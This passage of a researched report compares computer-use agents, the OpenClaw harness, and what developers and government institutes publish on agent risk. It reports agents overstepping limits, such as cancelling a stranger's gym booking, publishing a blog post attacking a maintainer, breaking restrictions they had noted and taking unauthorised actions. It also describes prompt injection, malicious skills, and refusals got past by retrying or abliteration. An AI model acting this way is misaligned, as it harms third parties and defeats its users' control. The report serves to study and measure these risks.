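| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 829 | 11.8% | 377 |

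CoAct-1, which divides work between clicking and writing code, shows the clearest difference between benchmark and arena results. It completes about 60% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 under the arena's limit of 50 steps. In the arena, Claude was ahead by ten points. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so that deficit could be due to chance, but it clearly did not keep its large benchmark lead. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenCUA-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B finish in the same order on both tests, although Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals".

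The researchers found that CoAct-1 often used code for tasks that were better done with the mouse, and that its coding errors didn't show up in the replay. The replay may also have hurt CoAct-1 because a voter who sees only the screen could miss work the agent did correctly in the background.

The tasks also differed from OSWorld's. A language model classified only 20.7% of a sample of 1,000 as similar. Requests averaged about 17 words, and many had no single right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both the OSWorld-like tasks and the rest. UI-TARS-1.5 rated higher on the OSWorld-like tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that agents overfit to static benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that OSWorld-like tasks state more clearly what the user wants.

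### What the voters saw go wrong

Even strong agents lost track of information in repetitive jobs, such as converting several files or compiling a season's sports statistics. When a request left out a file path, many agents guessed it instead of asking. Others understood the request but used the controls incorrectly, for example by adding new text after the old text instead of replacing it.

Correctness influenced users' votes the most. When both agents got a task right, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. An agent that failed a task could still win the vote if it had understood the request and tried to correct its mistakes.

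Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. The questions may have helped, but the agents that asked them well, Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, were strong anyway. Testing a single agent with and without questions would show whether the questions made a difference.

Voters risked little because the agents worked on rented machines and no real files were lost. The agents are also all from 2024 or 2025. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a newer arena that would run each task within minutes of a user writing it, so no model could have trained on it, but reports no measured results. Replacing the voters with a model would be cheaper, but *BrowserArena* (2025), a similar contest for web tasks, found a significant gap between models' preferences and people's.

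### How OpenClaw works

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own accounts, in November 2025. The user runs a program called the Gateway, usually on their own computer. According to the project's description, the Gateway receives messages from apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage, passes them to the agent, carries out its tool calls and sends back the reply. The tools include a browser, web search and shell commands.

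The agent uses a model that is supplied separately. InfoQ (2026) reported that since version 2.0, released in August 2026, the installer has looked for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models that the user already has.

In one example from OpenClaw, the user's brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find out and reply. For this small errand, the agent needs access to the user's messages and email, and permission to send messages in the user's name.

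According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk as plain text files. One file holds the user's preferences and another holds lasting facts and decisions. The harness loads both at the start of a session. The agent also writes dated notes, which it can search later. If the file of lasting facts grows too long, the model receives a shortened copy. A scheduled process called "dreaming" moves useful notes into that file but leaves out material from untrusted sources.

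If a user says they never want to fly before 8 am, the agent can save that preference and apply it to every later flight search. A hidden instruction on a hotel's web page to always book through the hotel's own site could affect later bookings in the same way if the agent saved it. This is presumably why OpenClaw tracks where its notes came from.

OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy". A saved note telling the agent to ask before paying is only text in the model's input, so the agent may not follow it. The Singapore and Korean safety institutes saw an agent write down a restriction and then break it. Firm limits have to come from approval settings or a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach.

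Users extend the agent with skills, each a folder of written instructions for a particular job, sometimes with a program to run. They can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub, but OpenClaw's *Skills* tells them to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them first. A downloaded skill normally goes into the user's workspace, where it is used instead of any built-in skill with the same name.

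OpenClaw's default settings mostly keep strangers out, but they do little to limit an agent working for its owner. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that, on a normal installation, only programs on the same computer can connect to the Gateway, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages in other conversations and other apps. Documentation from earlier in 2026 also lists the sandbox as off by default. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per Gateway, so people who don't trust each other shouldn't share one.

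### Which models people run in it

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, publishes a list of the ten models its OpenClaw users run most. The table groups the list of 4 December 2026 by developer.

| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens in the month | Share of the top ten's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 1 | 3.03 trillion | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.91 trillion | 34% |
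| MiniMax | 1 | 1.41 trillion | 17% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.69 trillion | 8% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.35 trillion | 4% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.13 trillion | 1% |

Six of the ten models have "Flash" in their names, a label developers usually give to smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, completed less than half as many OS-Omni tasks as the best closed models. The agent someone runs all day may therefore be much weaker than those at the top of the leaderboards.

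OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* covers only requests that go through OpenRouter. It leaves out people who connect a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, so it probably understates the use of closed models. It also leaves out models that run on the user's own computer. It doesn't give licences, so the table can't show exactly how much of the traffic goes to open-weight models.

The number of users is even less certain. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports millions of installations within days of OpenClaw's sudden rise in January 2026. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026), on a personal website, reports that OpenClaw has 373,616 GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to find again. Neither figure shows how many people still use the agent.

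Version 2.0 of OpenClaw had 933 contributors and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. An assessment from the spring may therefore describe rather different software from what people run now.

### Three incidents

In August 2026, an agent trying to book a place through an Australian gym's website found that the site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. The agent then told its user that he had moved from fourth place to third. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) quotes the message, and TechSpot also mentions the case.

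The website's flaw made this possible, but the model still tried it on a real person's reservation. The agent's permissions also contributed, since it could apparently send the request without approval. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model running in an open-source harness, so this failure isn't evidence about open-weight models. The quotation is the agent's own account, and agents sometimes report actions that never happened.

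In another case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free charting program matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of "prejudice". Shambaugh documented the episode, and Willison's *4 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) summarises it.

The cause is less clear here, because the model may have decided to write the post itself, or the owner may have asked for it or encouraged it through the file that sets the agent's personality. The agent's permissions clearly mattered, because an agent that needed approval to publish could only have drafted the attack.

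Outsiders caused the third problem by putting malicious skills on ClawHub. In January 2026, security researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. After more reports in February, ClawHub began scanning skills and blocking those it flagged. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. OpenClaw then banned the accounts involved. The harness made the attacks worse by giving skills broad access to the user's computer, so a better-behaved model would have only partly protected users.

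Reports like these show that a failure can happen, and often how, but measuring how often it happens would require counting all uses and all failures. The number of uses is unclear. OpenRouter's total for OpenClaw is 10.5 trillion tokens, apparently for one month, which would be 105 million tasks at 100,000 tokens each but only about five million at two million tokens each. Failures are also hard to count because some attract more attention than others. People notice a blog post that attacks somebody by name, but a user may never notice a stolen password.

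### What people hand over and where they step in

SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) reports that many people use OpenClaw to code, organise their inbox and manage their calendar. In Computer Agent Arena, 42% of requests were for information and 31% were to create or edit something, such as a document or presentation. Only 7% were mainly about navigating an interface. These shares partly reflect the ready-made starting screens that the website offered users.

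The evidence on travel covers searching and planning better than buying. Airbnb was among the 20 sites arena users opened most often, but the researchers had removed tasks that needed an account or a payment. Trip.com's acceptance rates measure how often people like a draft itinerary, not how often they would let an agent pay for the trip.

People can also make some of the choices themselves. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses when the user has a decision to make. In its user study, each participant completed nine tasks across three applications, using Morae, OpenAI's Operator and another agent. The study measured whether people knew what choices they had and what the agent had done. The researchers chose the tasks, so the study can't show when people would step in during their own work.

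Some early OpenClaw users kept their agents off their main computers. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate computers for their agents. A separate computer protects the files on a person's main computer, but not the email account that the agent signs in to.

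## Why capability scores and agent-level risks are published together

Someone deciding whether to let an agent sign in to their email often has little information beyond the documents released with its model. Anthropic's system cards and reports from several government institutes cover both what a model can do and what can go wrong when it acts. The model cards for two leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, give capability scores but no safety results.

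### What developers report

A model card describes a downloadable model, while a system card is the longer document that companies such as Anthropic publish with a new model. The table compares what Moonshot AI, Qwen and Anthropic report. The row for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, draws on *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

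| Release | Weights | Agent tasks | Safety tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (model card and launch post) | Open | Desktop use, web research, office work, coding | None | Advice to write limits into the prompt |
| Qwen3.8-27B (model card) | Open | Desktop, browser and phone use, office work, coding | None | None |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai's results, according to CAISI) | Open | Coding | None on hacking, agent security or safeguards | No test results |
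| Claude Opus 5 (system card) | Closed | Computer use, office work, coding | Malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, prompt injection | Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt |

Other open releases also advertise computer use. MiniMax announced that M3 can operate a desktop computer, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists OSWorld-Verified among its main benchmarks.

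K3's model card shows how often the model finishes a desktop task but not how often it obeys a hidden instruction. Developers may have run safety tests that don't appear in the table. Moonshot AI, for example, also issued a longer technical report on K3.

A footnote in K3's model card does mention refusals, but only those by rival models. On Moonshot AI's own coding benchmark of 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten and scored 64.8, compared with 72.9 for K3. If each refusal counted as zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have done as well on those ten tasks as on the other 70, it would have scored about 74 (64.8 ÷ 0.875) without the refusals, ahead of K3. OpenAI may have wanted the model to refuse, but in a table of capability scores a refusal looks like a lack of skill.

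Moonshot AI's launch post lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. The company says that because K3's training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks, the model may make decisions the user didn't expect when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. It doesn't report how often this happens. It advises users who need firm limits to write them into the prompt, but agents in the Singapore and Korean safety test sometimes broke restrictions they had just noted.

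### What government institutes add

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking, in which a prompt injection makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. In the hijacking test, agents worked in a simulated office where CAISI had hidden attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each situation, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

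Public attacks are a fairly easy test because developers can train a model to resist them, so CAISI also ran an automated system that kept developing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The automated test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do the same kind of work as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten agent tasks that involved developing attacks on part of the Chrome browser, it never refused, even though each task could run for 300 turns. The wording probably explains some of the difference, since the agent tasks didn't state a malicious purpose.

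CAISI has a stake in comparisons between Chinese and American models, because NIST, its parent agency, gives it a role in advancing American leadership in AI. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on individual hacking tasks, as CAISI did overall, and slightly below it on long attacks.

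### Why measure both

The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage. An agent that can read email can find a hotel confirmation, but it will also read any instruction a stranger has sent. CAISI and Anthropic both trace the risk of prompt injection to agents' need to work with outside material.

Risk can vary greatly with the task, even for a single model. Citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injection attempts all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a GUI system, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A reader who saw a high computer-use score alongside only the coding attack rate would badly underestimate the danger, so a developer that advertises computer use should also publish attack rates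 for it.

Researchers can sometimes measure both capability and risk in the same run. In the Singapore and Korean test, Baek and colleagues had the judge model read the agent's tool calls, including the contents of the emails it sent, so it could detect a leaked password that the agent's final message didn't mention. This takes little extra work when a benchmark already records full trajectories, but a run can reveal a leak only if the task gives the agent access to sensitive information.

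Researchers sometimes need separate runs to measure ability and risk. CAISI measured the closed models' hacking ability with their system-level safeguards turned off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It then tested security and refusals on the versions available to the public. Testing those with the safeguards off would have overstated the risk to the public.

Another reason to measure both is that the skills an agent needs for long tasks are also useful in an attack. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that K3 kept track of an attack, interpreted feedback from its tools and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. An office agent needs the same skills to complete an expense claim.

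UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 was also better at developing individual attacks, so the result doesn't show that the ability to sustain a long task made the difference. AISI says of its own tests that a model may stall because it lacks either that ability or hacking skill.

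### Does an office score predict danger?

Kimi K3's results are some evidence against inferring risk from ordinary benchmarks. Its OSWorld-Verified score is close to Claude Fable 5's. But when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing. The most capable models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, a much larger gap than the OSWorld-Verified score alone would have suggested.

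Developers can also widen that gap deliberately. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model made some of its largest gains in computer use but remained weaker at hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. General improvements also don't always make a model safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use, although it had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection.

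A score on office tasks shows that an agent is able to cause harm through mistakes such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person or confirming a booking twice. The agent can make these mistakes without hacking anything, because it uses the same buttons as it would for the correct action. Critics are right that the score is poor evidence of hacking ability. A trip-planning score is even weaker evidence, because an agent that only writes itineraries can't spend anyone's money.

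An agent's capability score doesn't show how likely it is to cause harm. Even weak agents completed many of the risky goals in RiOSWorld, so a low score doesn't mean an agent is safe. Developers therefore have good reason to measure the risk directly and publish it beside the score.

### How much depends on the set-up

A developer that releases a model's weights can't know which harness people will use or what access they will give it, so a single risk figure could mislead. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows that permissions matter. During one of AISI's routine hacking evaluations, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had turned off some of the agents' safety filters and given them access to the open internet, without which they couldn't have reached those people.

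But capability scores depend on the harness too, and developers publish them anyway. Developers could name the set-up for a safety test as they do for a benchmark. The model also affects safety results. When CAISI placed different models in the same simulated office, some withstood many more attacks than others.

Developers of closed models face the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the Claude app's safety instructions than through the programming interface without them. A company that builds its own agent on that interface can't assume that the app's results apply to its agent.

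Testing more than one set-up helps if only one thing changes at a time. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot AI's hosted K3 with the official weights running on another company's servers. The hosted version had reasoning turned on and a filter, while the other had neither. Any difference in their results could come from the reasoning, the filter or both. A third set-up, with reasoning but no filter, would separate the two effects.

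### What changes when the weights are public

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how the model is used, ban people who misuse it, withdraw it and change its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, decided that Claude Fable 5.1 would allow some searches for software flaws that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights.

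People can also modify the weights to remove the remaining refusals, for instance through abliteration, but often they don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint UK and US test.

This matters much more for deliberate misuse than for accidents. A criminal can keep an old copy of a model and remove its refusals, but someone who wants help with their inbox has good reason to keep the safeguards and install safer versions as they appear. For accidental harm, a released model is therefore more like other software, where a fix protects the people who install it.

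Open release also has benefits, some of which come from the same loss of developer control. AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, which would suit an agent that handles passports and bank statements. They can also rely on the model because the developer can't change or withdraw it.

*OpenCUA* (2025) argues that researchers need open systems to study agents' abilities, limitations and risks, because agents will increasingly make consequential decisions for people. CAISI's work supports this. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, and any laboratory with enough computing power could do the same. The public can't repeat CAISI's hacking tests of the closed models, because those tests used special versions with some safeguards disabled.

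Open weights let outsiders study a model, but people may start using it before anyone has done so. After the release, the developer also can't fix copies whose owners don't want the fix. These are strong reasons to test a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, when Moonshot AI still had a few days to change or withhold the weights.
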